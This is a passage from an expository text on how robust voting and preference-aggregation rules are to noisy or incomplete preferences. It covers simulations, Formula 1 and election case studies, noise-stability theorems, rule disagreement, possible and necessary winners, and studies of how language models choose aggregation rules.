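The researchers first checked their method on 800 synthetic elections with 100 voters and ten candidates each, which an earlier project had generated with a wide variety of models. For each of the five rules, the 50%-winner thresholds from the Mallows method correlated at 0.98 or higher with those from sampling at fixed distances. To compare the rules, the researchers used a separate set of elections, also with 100 voters and ten candidates each. They generated the voters' rankings by adding Mallows noise to one common ranking, with 500 elections at each of 16 levels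 of disagreement.

Copeland was the most robust rule, followed by Borda, Bucklin, STV and plurality, though Copeland and Borda were fairly similar. The rules differed most when voters' rankings were completely random. In that case, the average threshold was about 0.2 (4.5 swaps per ballot) for plurality and STV, and about 0.4 for the other three.

Plurality does badly for two reasons. A candidate with many second places can win after a few swaps, although the plurality scores don't reflect this. The winner also has the most first places to lose and often has little chance of gaining more. Under Borda, a swap can raise or lower a candidate almost anywhere on a ballot, so random gains and losses tend to balance.

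The order depends on the kind of electorate. When the researchers split the voters into two opposed camps by reversing each ballot with a probability of 50 per cent, Copeland winners became fragile where the camps were most uniform. As in the earlier example with 51 and 49 voters, only a small difference in the sizes of the camps decides the result. Boehmer and colleagues therefore regard fragility as the better response here, so high robustness does not always count in a rule's favour.

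### Formula 1 seasons and political elections

The same study tested real Formula 1 results, treating each race's result as a vote that ranks the drivers and using a points scale to determine the season's champion. In the 38 seasons from 1981 to 2018, the average 50%-winner threshold was 0.36, and in eight seasons it was below 0.1.

The 2007 champion led two rivals by a single point. At norm-φ = 0.0025 (about five expected swaps over the season), he lost the title 22 per cent of the time. At the same noise level, the champions of five other close seasons each lost the title more than 10 per cent of the time. In 2007, 20 of the 357 possible single swaps would have taken the title from the champion, so one random swap had a 5.6 per cent chance of changing the outcome. Most swaps involved drivers with no chance of winning the championship.

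The 1994 season was also decided by one point, and the champion's results made him vulnerable. He won eight of the 16 races, came second in two, and did not start or did not finish the other six. A win was worth 10 points, second place 6 and third place 4. Of the 12 swaps that involve him, eight turn a win into a second place, two turn a second place into a third, and two turn a second place into a win. Ten of the 12 therefore make the runner-up champion. Once norm-φ reached 0.0275, the runner-up was more likely than he was to be champion.

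Political elections were usually much more robust. Boehmer and colleagues treated each constituency as one voter that ranks the parties by their local results, and the party with the most seats as the plurality winner. They examined 1,317 Polish town council elections from 2014, of which 124 ended in a tie. Among the rest, the average threshold was 0.78. The threshold was below 0.5 in 98 elections, or about 8 per cent, and below 0.2 in only seven.

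In ten of the twelve UK general elections from 1974 to 2019, the threshold was at least 0.9. The clearest exception was February 1974, when Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. The threshold was 0.07, and about 13 expected swaps among 635 constituencies were enough to give Labour an 11.7 per cent chance of losing its lead. Labour won again that October by 42 seats, and the threshold was 0.5. Boehmer and colleagues take the difference as a sign that many voters can change their minds within months, so larger amounts of noise may be realistic too.

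The high political thresholds may partly reflect the method. Many parties contest only some constituencies, and the noise never adds a party to a ballot it wasn't already on. A party that stands almost everywhere can therefore stay ahead of rivals that stand in few places, even if every ballot becomes completely random. Each ballot in these elections also gives the order of parties in one constituency, so a swap may represent thousands of votes rather than one voter's error.

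### When the gap is misleading

Score gaps do predict flip probabilities, but not very well. Across the Formula 1 seasons, the correlation between the gap and the 50%-winner threshold was 0.66, and across the Polish elections it was 0.48. Some individual cases disagree sharply:

| Season | Champion's lead in points | Result under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3 | Runner-up becomes the likelier winner at norm-φ = 0.0275 |
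| 2008 | 1 | Champion remains the likeliest winner up to norm-φ = 0.5 |
| 2010 | 6 | Threshold of 0.0475 |
| 2016 | 5 | Threshold higher than in 2010 |
| 2014 | 42 | Threshold of 0.4325, but a 10 per cent chance of losing at norm-φ = 0.04 |

The 2014 season also shows that the threshold is a weak summary. The champion looked safe by that measure, yet a small amount of noise created a serious risk of a different champion.

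In the 800 synthetic elections, *On the Robustness of Winners* found the same thing under plurality. When the winner led by ten votes, pushing the winner's chance below 50 per cent took between 4.5 and 18 swaps per ballot. One winner with a lead of three votes stayed above 50 per cent until about 16 swaps per ballot. In another election, the candidate who originally came seventh became the most likely winner after about 4.5 swaps per ballot. Few voters ranked her first, but she had the highest Borda score by a wide margin, which means many voters already ranked her near the top. Large leads were a more reliable sign of robustness, since every winner with a lead above 25 votes withstood at least nine swaps per ballot.

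The smallest flipping change can be even less informative than the gap. Boehmer and Boehmer (2024), in *Worst- and Average-Case Robustness of Stable Matchings*, studied matchings between two groups, such as students and schools. A matching is stable if no two agents would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. In almost all of their 544 synthetic cases, most with 50 agents on each side, a single well-chosen swap could make the standard matching unstable, so the size of the smallest flipping change could hardly distinguish the cases.

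In most cases, an average of one to two random swaps per preference list brought a stable matching's chance of remaining stable below 50 per cent, but some matchings held up much better. In 49 cases, choosing the stable matching that gave agents the best average rank for their partners more than doubled the number of swaps needed to reach that point. An organiser could therefore obtain a more durable matching from the same preferences.

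### Errors that are unequal or shared

The Mallows results depend on three assumptions, any of which can fail: every voter is equally prone to error, all swaps of adjacent options in a ranking are equally likely, and one voter's errors are independent of another's.

Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that treating all swaps as equally likely is unrealistic. Two drivers who finish a tenth of a second apart could easily have finished in the opposite order, while a driver who wins by a minute would probably still have won. Similarly, a person who finds two options nearly identical and strongly dislikes a third could easily rank the similar options in either order, but would probably still rank the third below them. Weighting swaps by these differences would require ratings or finishing times, which rankings don't include.

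Unequal reliability matters less when the rule adds up ratings. In the running example, the flip probability is still 38 per cent if four stakeholders make no errors and the fifth's errors have a standard deviation of 2.24, because the variances still add up to 10. But the organiser could then remove most of the uncertainty by checking one person's answers.

Shared errors are more serious. If the description of option A leaves out a cost, everyone may overrate A, and the errors will not cancel however many people take part. Suppose every rating's error still has a standard deviation of 1, but a fraction ρ of its variance comes from a component common to everyone who rates that option. The components for A and B are independent of each other. The variance of the difference between the two sums is then 2n(1 + (n − 1)ρ) instead of 2n. If A's average lead per person is always 0.2 points, the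 flip probabilities are:

| Stakeholders | Gap | No shared error | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 38% | 39% | 41% |
| 50 | 10 | 16% | 30% | 38% |
| 500 | 100 | 0.08% | 27% | 38% |

Shared error makes little difference in the group of five because the result was already very uncertain. In the group of 500, a shared component that accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance raises the flip probability from less than one in a thousand to more than one in four.

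Opinion polls provide evidence that errors of this kind are common. Their stated margins of error usually cover only the random error from who happens to be sampled. *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026) recounts a study by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, who found that the total error of election polls from 1998 to 2014 was about twice what the stated margins implied. Polls of the same election often share part of that error. Doubling the stated margin doesn't always fix the problem because, as the survey statistician Raphael Nishimura points out in the same source, a very large sample that was not drawn at random can have a tiny stated margin and still be further from the truth than a small, carefully drawn one.

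Shared error can also flip many results at once. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) quotes a forecast of the 2024 US presidential election in which a repeat of the 2020 polling error would give Donald Trump all seven swing states. If the polls overestimated his margin by four points in every state, Kamala Harris would win all seven. Treating the states as independent coin tosses would make either sweep look very unlikely.

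Noise tests can include random error shared by a group of voters. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025) multiplies each voter's weight by two random factors, one for the voter and one for the voter's party, both drawn from the same normal distribution centred on 1. The individual factors alone would hardly have changed the parties' totals, because they largely average out. For a party with 1,000 equally weighted supporters, their combined effect on the total is only about a thirtieth of the party factor's.

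Some correlations between errors make a decision safer. If half the variance of each person's errors comes from a generous or harsh mood that affects A and B equally, that half cancels in the comparison, and the flip probability in the running example falls from 38 to 33 per cent. Shared errors that favour one option over another don't cancel in this way. The Mallows tests of UK elections didn't include any, so they probably understate the risk that a late national swing across many constituencies would have changed which party came first.

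## Why every aggregation rule has flip points, and what stability costs

In the simulations above, Copeland and Borda winners withstood more noise than plurality winners did. It is natural to ask whether a better rule could avoid knife-edge decisions altogether. No rule that responds to preferences can, and the argument needs only three premises:

1. The rule gives exactly one decision for every profile.
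2. At least two profiles lead to different decisions.
3. A series of swaps can turn any profile into any other profile with the same stakeholders and options.

If two profiles lead to different decisions and we turn the first into the second one swap at a time, at least one swap must change the decision. The profiles just before and just after that swap are both knife-edge at one swap.

Suppose five people all rank A first, B second and C third, and pairwise majority decides. If they swap A and B one person at a time, A's lead over B shrinks from 5–0 to 4–1 and then to 3–2, and the third swap puts B ahead by 3–2. The unanimous profile is three swaps away from flipping, but any series of single swaps that reverses the result must pass through a flip point.

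The third premise holds because turning one ranking of m options into another takes at most m(m − 1)/2 swaps, so changing five people's rankings of three options takes at most 15 swaps in total. The first premise fails for a rule that sometimes reports a tie, but the argument still works if a tie counts as a separate outcome. A single swap may then turn a win for A into a tie instead of a win for B. A rule that violates the second premise makes the same decision whatever anyone prefers.

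Some flip points also give a voter a reason to misreport. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any non-dictatorial rule that can elect at least three options has a profile in which some voter gets a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives an example with the Borda count. One voter ranks four options a, b, c, d, and another ranks them c, a, d, b. Option a wins with 5 points to c's 4. If the second voter submits c, d, b, a instead, her favourite, c, wins with 4 points to a's 3.

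The path argument proves that flip points exist, but they can be very rare. If 20 people vote between A and B, and B wins only when all 20 choose it, one changed vote can flip the outcome in just 21 of the 1,048,576 possible profiles. But this rule is heavily biased towards A. Under a balanced rule, each option wins in half of all possible profiles. *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2021) proves that, among balanced rules with an odd number of voters, majority minimises the number of profiles in which a given number of changed votes can flip the outcome. Even under majority, one changed vote can flip the outcome in 20 of the 32 profiles of five voters, and in about 16 per cent of the profiles of 101 voters. These figures count every possible profile equally, but real groups may produce close profiles more or less often.

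### Ratings, lotteries and divisible outcomes

The conclusion is stronger for ratings because they can change by arbitrarily small amounts. If every rating moves gradually from its value in one profile to its value in another profile with a different decision, the decision must jump somewhere on the way, because there is nothing between one option and the next. Profiles on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together, so any rule that responds to ratings and picks a single option has knife-edge profiles at every perturbation size. In the running example, if S1's rating of B rises from 6 while everything else stays the same, A still wins under the sum of ratings at 6.99, and B wins at 7.01.

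There are two ways to avoid flip points, and in both the rule no longer picks one option from a fixed list. One is to have the rule give each option a probability, which can change gradually. Isaksson and Mossel (2009) call such rules "fuzzy" in *Maximally Stable Gaussian Partitions with Discrete Applications*. For example, the organiser could pick a stakeholder at random and adopt her favourite. In the running example, A would then have a 60 per cent chance and B and C 20 per cent each. If S1 swapped A and B, A and B would have 40 per cent each.

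Even a lottery can't make the changes arbitrarily small. Suppose the rule always adopts a unanimous favourite, and n people who all favour A switch to B one at a time. A's probability falls from 1 to 0 in n steps, so some step must lower it by at least 1/n. Picking a random stakeholder's favourite achieves this minimum, lowering A's probability by exactly 1/n at each step. In a group of five, that is 20 percentage points per person. The draw also selects a single option, so two draws from the same profile can produce different decisions.

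The other way to avoid flip points is to make the outcome divisible. If five residents each propose how much of a budget should go to parks and the city adopts the average, a resident who raises her proposal by £500 raises the result by only £100. This helps only if partial amounts are useful. If a playground has a fixed price, the city must either fund it or not, and a small change in one proposal can again flip the decision.

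### How often random errors flip a majority vote

Since every responsive rule has flip points, rules can differ only in how often errors carry a profile across one. Noise stability measures this for two options. In the version that O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, describes, each voter is equally likely to choose either option, independently of the others, and a faulty machine then misrecords each vote with probability d. Score the first option as +1 and the second as −1. The noise stability of a rule is the average product of the decision on the true votes and the decision on the recorded votes:

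noise stability = 1 − 2 × (chance that the two decisions differ)

Stability is 1 if errors never change the decision and 0 if they change it half the time. It is an average over all possible profiles, so it describes a rule, whereas the flip probability in the previous section described one profile.

For majority in a large group, the chance of a flip has a simple formula. Each voter's true and recorded votes have a correlation of (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d, and the true and recorded totals have the same correlation. By the central limit theorem, the two totals behave almost like a pair of normal variables. One can picture such a pair as two arrows from the same point, at an angle θ whose cosine is 1 − 2d. Draw a line through that point in a random direction. The two totals have opposite signs exactly when the line passes between the arrows. The line's direction can be anywhere in a half-turn of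 π radians, and it separates the arrows over a range of θ, so

flip probability = θ/π = arccos(1 − 2d)/π

This result is known as Sheppard's formula. If the machine misrecords 1 per cent of votes, the flip probability is about 6.4 per cent.

For small d, the formula is close to (2/π)√d, so the flip probability grows with the square root of the error rate. Cutting misrecording from 1 per cent to a quarter of a per cent only halves the flip probability, to 3.2 per cent. With 10,000 voters, for example, random votes give one option a lead with a standard deviation of 100 votes, and misrecording 1 per cent of them shifts that lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 20. The errors can flip the outcome when the lead is about as small as the shift. The typical shift is proportional to the square root of the number of misrecorded votes, so a quarter of the errors produces half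 the shift. Both the lead and the shift grow with the square root of the number of voters, so a larger electorate is no safer.

The formula overstates the risk in small groups. At the same 1 per cent error rate, the exact flip probability is 1.8 per cent for five voters and 5.4 per cent for 101. With five voters, two errors at once are rare, so the risk grows roughly in proportion to the error rate d, not to its square root.

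The 6.4 per cent figure also depends heavily on the assumption that votes are evenly split on average. If each of 10,000 voters has a 52 per cent chance of choosing the first option, misrecording lowers this to 51.96 per cent in the recorded votes. The expected lead is still almost 400 votes, so the flip probability drops to about 0.003 per cent. By the jury theorem described earlier, this probability approaches zero as the group grows. In *Designing Stable Elections*, Heilman also questions the assumption of independence, since friends share views and read similar news, though he finds it more plausible for a large population. The square-root relation therefore suits contests whose outcome nobody could have predicted, and it does not estimate how often real decisions flip.

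### Why the most stable rule is a dictatorship

Majority is far from the most stable rule. If one voter decides everything, errors in the other votes don't matter, and a 1 per cent error rate changes the decision 1 per cent of the time. No balanced rule can do better. The proof Mossel gives starts by writing the rule as a sum of terms, each a coefficient times the product of the votes of some set of voters. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Misrecording each vote with probability d shrinks the contribution of a term with k voters by a factor of (1 − 2d)^k, so terms with more voters shrink more. A balanced rule has no constant term, so it is most stable when all its weight is on single-voter terms, which gives a noise stability of 1 − 2d and a flip probability of d. Only a dictatorship, or a rule that always chooses the opposite of one voter's vote, has that form.

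The next table compares four rules for 101 voters who choose between A and B. Only the first rule is unbalanced.

| Rule | Flip probability at 1% misrecording | Profiles that one changed vote can flip |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 0% | 0% |
| Dictatorship | 1% | 100% |
| Majority | 5.4% | 16% |
| Choose A if it has an odd number of votes | 44% | 100% |

A dictatorship is the safest balanced rule against random errors, but someone who can choose which vote to change can always flip the decision by changing the dictator's. Majority is the safest balanced rule against such targeted changes.

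Stability alone is no reason to choose a rule. The two most stable rules in the table ignore all or nearly all of the voters. A rule that always elects the option with fewer votes would be just as stable as majority rule, because it flips in the same cases.

### Influence and the Majority Is Stablest theorem

Comparing rules that take everyone into account requires a way to exclude dictatorships. One way is to measure each voter's influence, which is the probability that changing her vote would change the decision when all votes are random. Under a dictatorship, the dictator's influence is 100 per cent and everyone else's is zero. Under majority rule, each voter's influence is 37.5 per cent in a group of five and about 8 per cent in a group of 101. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size.

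Influence can be very uneven even when no voter is a dictator. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution needs the support of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. A permanent member's vote is decisive in 848 of the 16,384 combinations of the other members' votes, and a non-permanent member's vote in only 84, based on the counts in *Designing Stable Elections*.

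The Majority Is Stablest theorem states that, among balanced rules in which every voter has little influence, essentially none is more stable than majority. More exactly, for any error rate d between 0 and one half and any tolerance ε, there is a threshold τ such that every balanced rule in which no voter's influence exceeds τ has a flip probability of at least

arccos(1 − 2d)/π − ε

O'Donnell recounts that Khot and co-authors conjectured this in 2004 while studying how hard it is to divide a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved it in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (2008). They show that when no voter has much influence, replacing the votes with normal random variables barely changes the result. The question then becomes a geometric one that Christer Borell had already answered.

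The theorem shows that in large groups, when votes are random and evenly split, a rule that gives every voter little influence can't have a flip probability much below majority's, which is 6.4 per cent at a 1 per cent error rate. Organisers who want more stability must give some voters noticeable influence or favour one option in advance. The theorem doesn't help a committee of five, where everyone's influence is large.

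A rule can easily be less stable than a single majority vote, even if it gives every voter little influence. Suppose many groups of equal size each take a majority vote, and a majority of the groups decides. An error rate of 1 per cent flips 6.4 per cent of the group results, and applying the formula again to those errors gives a probability of about 16 per cent that the final outcome flips. Heilman calculates that with 51 equal groups and very rare errors, the two-stage vote flips 5.7 times as often as a single majority vote. In simulations with the actual sizes of the US states, the ratio was still more than four. The two-stage vote is also less stable in the worst case. In the 2000 presidential election, 269 changed votes in Florida would have been enough to change the winner, although the national popular vote margin was about 500,000.

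### Three or more options

With three or more options, plurality takes the place of majority. Isaksson and Mossel state the Plurality Is Stablest conjecture for elections in which each voter names one option, all options are equally likely to be named, and errors replace some votes with randomly chosen options. The replacement may match the original vote, so with two options, redrawing 2 per cent of votes misrecords 1 per cent. According to the conjecture, plurality is essentially the most stable of all rules that give every option an equal chance of winning and every voter little influence.

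Isaksson and Mossel prove that this is equivalent to a geometric conjecture about how to divide space into equal regions so that two correlated random points from a normal distribution are as likely as possible to land in the same region. For three options, the conjectured best division of the plane is three 120-degree sectors that meet at the centre.

Mathematicians have proved this only for three options and heavy noise. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (Heilman, 2023) covers cases where errors redraw at least about 89 per cent of votes. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (Heilman, 2026) lowers that threshold to 60 per cent. By the formula in the 2026 paper, errors at that level change the plurality winner about 51 per cent of the time, so the proof doesn't yet cover the error rates that matter to an organiser.

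The literature sometimes makes these results sound stronger than they are. *Designing Stable Elections* describes the case of very small noise as proved, but Heilman's 2023 paper omits it from its list of proved cases and treats the corresponding geometric theorem as the limit in which noise vanishes. *On the Propeller Conjecture* (Heilman 2026) describes the three-option case as verified for a majority of correlations, but that majority includes negative correlations, at which recorded votes tend to differ from the true ones. It also lists the case of four or more options as open. The conjecture is false if the options have unequal chances of winning, whereas the two-option theorem has a version for that case, with a shifted threshold for majority.

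The conjecture is consistent with the finding that plurality had the least robust winners of the five rules, because the two assume different ballots and errors. In the simulations behind that finding, voters ranked all the options, and the noise swapped adjacent options in a ranking. In the conjecture, voters name a single option, so Borda and Copeland lack the rankings they need, and an error replaces the whole vote.

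The type of noise matters even when the ballots are rankings. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, simulated elections with random rankings of three options and redrew whole ballots. The share of elections in which the winner changed was:

| Rule | 1% of ballots redrawn | 10% of ballots redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% |
| STV | 7.8% | 22.5% |
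| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% |

Copeland went from the most robust rule under swaps to the least robust of these four. Ties may be part of the reason. When voters rank three options at random, about 8.8 per cent of large elections produce a cycle, which gives all three options the same Copeland score. Plurality and Borda were almost equal, and Heilman proves that the difference between them disappears as the number of voters grows.

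Swapping neighbouring options on ballots flips the outcome more often under plurality than under Borda, whereas redrawing ballots at random affects both rules equally. In a large group with random rankings, the flip probability under either rule depends only on the correlation between the points a ballot gives an option before and after the error. Redrawing 1 per cent of ballots lowers this correlation from 1 to 0.99 under both rules. Suppose instead that there are ten options and every ballot undergoes one random swap of neighbours. Under Borda, two options gain or lose a single point on a scale from 0 to 9, so the correlation falls only to 0.988. Under plurality, one swap in nine moves the ballot's only point to another option, and the correlation falls to 0.877. One swap per ballot therefore has the same effect as redrawing 1.2 per cent of ballots under Borda and 12 per cent under plurality.

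This difference depends on the error swapping neighbouring options in the ranking. If the error instead swaps two options at random places, the correlation falls to 0.78 under both rules. Plurality is thus a poor choice if voters tend to confuse options they like about equally, but it is no worse than Borda if the likely error is a clerk filing one person's ballot under another's name.

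## Decisions that depend on the rule or that preferences leave open

The tests described so far keep the aggregation rule fixed and change the preferences. In the running example, changing the rule alone is enough to change the winner:

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 3 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Pairwise majority (rivals beaten) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Sum of ratings | 31 | 30 | 24 | A |
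| Borda | 6 | 6 | 3 | A and B tie |
| Maximin (lowest rating) | 2 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Product of ratings | 5,040 | 7,560 | 1,296 | B |

The Nash product multiplies the ratings instead of adding them, so low ratings hurt an option more than they do in a sum. If S3 raised A's rating from 2 to 3, A's sum would rise by one point, but its product would rise by 50% and tie with B's.

A decision is rule-dependent if changing the rule changes the decision for the same profile. Here, the open question is whether three people's preference for A should outweigh S3's strong dislike of it. Recounting the ratings or asking the five people again would not answer that question, because the ratings are not in doubt.

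A small gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision to depend on the rule. The following profiles, each with five stakeholders and two options, cover the four combinations of small or large gap with a decision that does or doesn't depend on the rule. The first is the running example without C.

| Gap | Do the rules agree? | Ratings of X | Ratings of Y | Sums | Lowest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
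| Small | No | 9, 8, 2, 7, 5 | 6, 5, 7, 6, 6 | 31–30 | 2–5 |
| Large | No | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40–20 | 0–4 |
| Small | Yes | 6, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 4, 6, 6 | 27–26 | 5–4 |
| Large | Yes | 9, 9, 8, 8, 9 | 3, 2, 4, 3, 2 | 43–14 | 8–2 |

In the 40–20 profile, X wins under the sum and Y wins under maximin, and neither result could flip even if every rating were off by just under two points. In the 27–26 profile, X wins under every rule in the first table, but if the third stakeholder raised their rating of Y from 4 to 6, Y would win under all of them except maximin, where the options would tie.

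### How often rules disagree

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) compared five rules on real rankings from sources such as Formula 1, the Tour de France and published lists of cities. The share of elections in which two rules chose the same winner ranged from 74 per cent for plurality and Borda to 96 per cent for STV and a two-round version of plurality. Agreement was high mainly because 86 per cent of the elections had an option that beat every rival head to head, and the rules usually chose it. In elections without such an option, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair of rules except STV and two-round plurality, which still agreed in 82 per cent.

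Committees may be less sensitive to the choice of rule. In *Proportionality in Practice* (2025), most pairs of the five committee rules agreed in a majority of elections, and when two committees differed, it was often by only one member.

All of these rules use rankings, so the figures don't cover disagreements about how much strong feelings should count. In the running example, A beats both rivals head to head but loses under maximin and the product.

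In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) found that the sum and the product disagree in 17 per cent of about a million randomly generated cases, but in only 0.7 per cent of 12,600 cases from a large survey about unavoidable car accidents. For a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas, their table gives 15 per cent, but the counts beside it, 1,521 out of 98,694, work out at 1.5 per cent. The researchers describe all these figures as ballpark estimates that depend heavily on how one turns the data into numbers.

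### Which compromise people prefer

Moore and colleagues also asked people to choose between the two rules' recommendations. The researchers treat the sum as the utilitarian approach, which maximises total benefit, and the product as a version of the contractualist approach, which aims for an outcome everyone could agree to.

Participants saw three proposals from a health department, each with a stated benefit for three equal-sized groups, and chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 to 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

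When the rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, 145 to 165 responses matched the product and 24 to 38 matched the sum. Participants still preferred the product when the only chart showed each proposal's total benefit as an area, which should have favoured the sum.

The result without charts is weaker evidence than it looks. In control cases where both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of responses chose it, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing, so many participants may not have followed the numbers. The phrase "best compromise" may also have steered them away from lopsided proposals. All participants were adults in the United States.

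Participants also favoured the product over maximin when the two disagreed, so their preference was not simply for protecting whoever is worst off. Of the three rules, the sum is the least inequality-averse and maximin the most, with the product in between.

Applying this finding to ratings requires care, because the winner under the product can depend on where the scale starts. If the five stakeholders in the running example had used a scale from 10 to 20, adding 10 to every rating, A would win under the product by 1,046,520 to 1,044,480. The sum and maximin would choose the same options as before. The winner under the sum can change when one stakeholder uses a wider scale. If S3 alone used a scale from 0 to 20 and doubled every rating, B would overtake A by 37 to 33. Both products would double, so B would still win under the product.

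### Letting the data choose the rule

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose among rules that are all acceptable. The method splits the stakeholders at random into two groups, applies each rule to each group separately, and selects the rule whose two results differ least on average. It resembles an experiment that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, ran in 2014 and 2021, in which two panels reviewed the same papers. Both times, the panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers, which many took as a sign that the process was arbitrary.

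Berker and colleagues compare full rankings, but comparing only winners is enough for the running example. There are ten ways to split five people into a pair and a trio. Under the sum, the pair and the trio never choose the same winner. For A to win in both, it would have to lead B by at least one point in each, but its total lead is only one point. B and C can't win in both because they trail A overall. Under maximin, B wins in both groups in three of the ten splits, so maximin does better on this test.

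Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all options alike and all voters alike, because a rule that always chose the same option would pass the test perfectly. People still have to decide which rules are acceptable. The method also leaves flip points in place. Choosing a rule from the profile and then applying it is itself an aggregation rule, so the path argument from the previous section applies to it.

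### Which rule language models apply

An assistant that recommends one option to several people has to settle on a rule for choosing it. Du tested how three language models do this when two users rate five options. One experiment used randomly generated ratings and the other used real film ratings. Each included 600 profiles in which the sum and maximin rules lead to different options.

When the users asked for a recommendation without mentioning a rule, the models named a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of these cases. When the users told the models not to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models named a single option in one of 3,600 responses. They almost always explained what different approaches would lead to and asked which one to use. When the users let them choose the approach, the models always recommended an option.

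The next table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the sum. Nearly all the others matched maximin.

| Model | Random ratings, no rule mentioned | Random ratings, model may choose | Film ratings, no rule mentioned | Film ratings, model may choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

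When Du told the models which of the two rules to use, they chose the correct option in all 1,500 trials, so the differences don't come from poor arithmetic. Some of the variation is instability, since a model sometimes changed its choice when given the same prompt again.

In one profile, one user rated option C 1 and the other rated it 9, while both rated option D 4. When the models could choose the approach, GPT and Qwen recommended C, which has the larger sum, and Claude recommended D, which has the higher minimum. D also has the larger product, 16 to 9, so choosing D doesn't prove that a model used maximin. Du selected these profiles because the rules conflict on them, so the audit can't show how often the choice of rule matters in ordinary use.

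### Possible and necessary winners

Even when everyone accepts the rule, the available preferences may not settle the decision. Suppose the group in the running example uses Borda and S5 has not answered yet. The other four give A 6 points, B 5 and C 1, and S5 could rank the options in six ways:

| S5's ranking | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | 6 | 1 | A |
| A, C, B | 8 | 5 | 2 | A |
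| C, A, B | 7 | 5 | 3 | A |
| B, A, C | 7 | 7 | 1 | Tie |
| C, B, A | 6 | 6 | 3 | Tie |
| B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |

Konczak and Lang introduced two terms for such cases in 2005, which Xia and Conitzer (2014) use in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*. A possible winner wins under at least one completion of the missing preferences, and a necessary winner wins under every completion. Here A and B are possible winners, C is not, and there is no necessary winner. If S5 reveals only that C is her favourite, B can no longer win outright, though it can still tie with A.

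Under plurality, A already has three of the five first places, so it is a necessary winner even if neither S3 nor S5 answers, and the organiser can stop asking. A's win could still be knife-edge, because A would no longer be certain to win if S1 had misranked A and B.

For Borda and other rules that award points by position, a fast method finds necessary winners. It compares the leading option with one rival at a time and completes each ballot in the way that helps that rival most. If no rival can catch up, the leader is a necessary winner. Finding possible winners is harder because an option must beat all its rivals in the same completion, and a completion that pushes one rival down may push another up. Xia and Conitzer prove that finding possible winners is NP-hard under Borda, even if each ballot leaves at most four pairs of options unordered. Under Copeland and STV, finding either kind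 of winner is hard.

The same terms apply when the procedure is uncertain. *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda* (2009) studies votes in which options face each other in sequence and the loser of each round drops out. If three options beat one another in a cycle, whichever enters last wins, so every option is a possible winner and none is a necessary winner.

Complete preferences can also leave no option that meets the stated requirement, as when pairwise majorities form such a cycle. Ties can have this effect in matching problems. Suppose two interns and two supervisors are all indifferent about whom they work with. Super stability, a strict requirement, rules out any matching in which an intern and a supervisor who are not paired would be at least as happy with each other as with their assigned partners. Both possible matchings fail this requirement, and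 collecting more preferences would not help if everyone really is indifferent.

### Whether language models notice an open question

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tested whether four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B) can identify cases where preferences don't determine an answer. All four are older than the models in Du's audit, so newer models may do better.

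In one task, a model received someone's ranking of 50 items and had to say which of two bundles that person would prefer. If one bundle contains the first and fourth items and the other the second and third, the ranking doesn't determine the answer. The models were nearly always right when one bundle was clearly better, but when the ranking left the answer open, they recognised this at most 20 per cent of the time. They usually chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when the other bundle contained 20 items. Counting an answer as correct if it stated the assumption that the highest-ranked item decides the preference raised the highest score only to 23 per cent. Letting the models write code didn't help, because they built the same assumption into the program.

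In another task, GPT-5.2 had to count how many people prefer one option to another. With 50 options, it was always right when the rankings were complete, but its accuracy fell to 40 per cent when some were incomplete. Most of its errors came from assuming that people prefer an option they ranked to one they left out. Nobody had told the model to assume this, although the assumption can be reasonable, and in the study's own matching tasks unranked partners count as unacceptable.

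Some models made the opposite mistake. Given 150 pairwise comparisons among 100 items, GPT-5.2 recognised 97 per cent of the pairs whose order the comparisons left open, but correctly ordered only 17 per cent of the pairs settled by a long chain of comparisons. Claude recognised none of the open pairs and correctly ordered all of the settled ones. When the question became multiple choice, with "not enough information" as an option, Claude recognised every open pair, but its accuracy on the settled pairs fell to 33 per cent.

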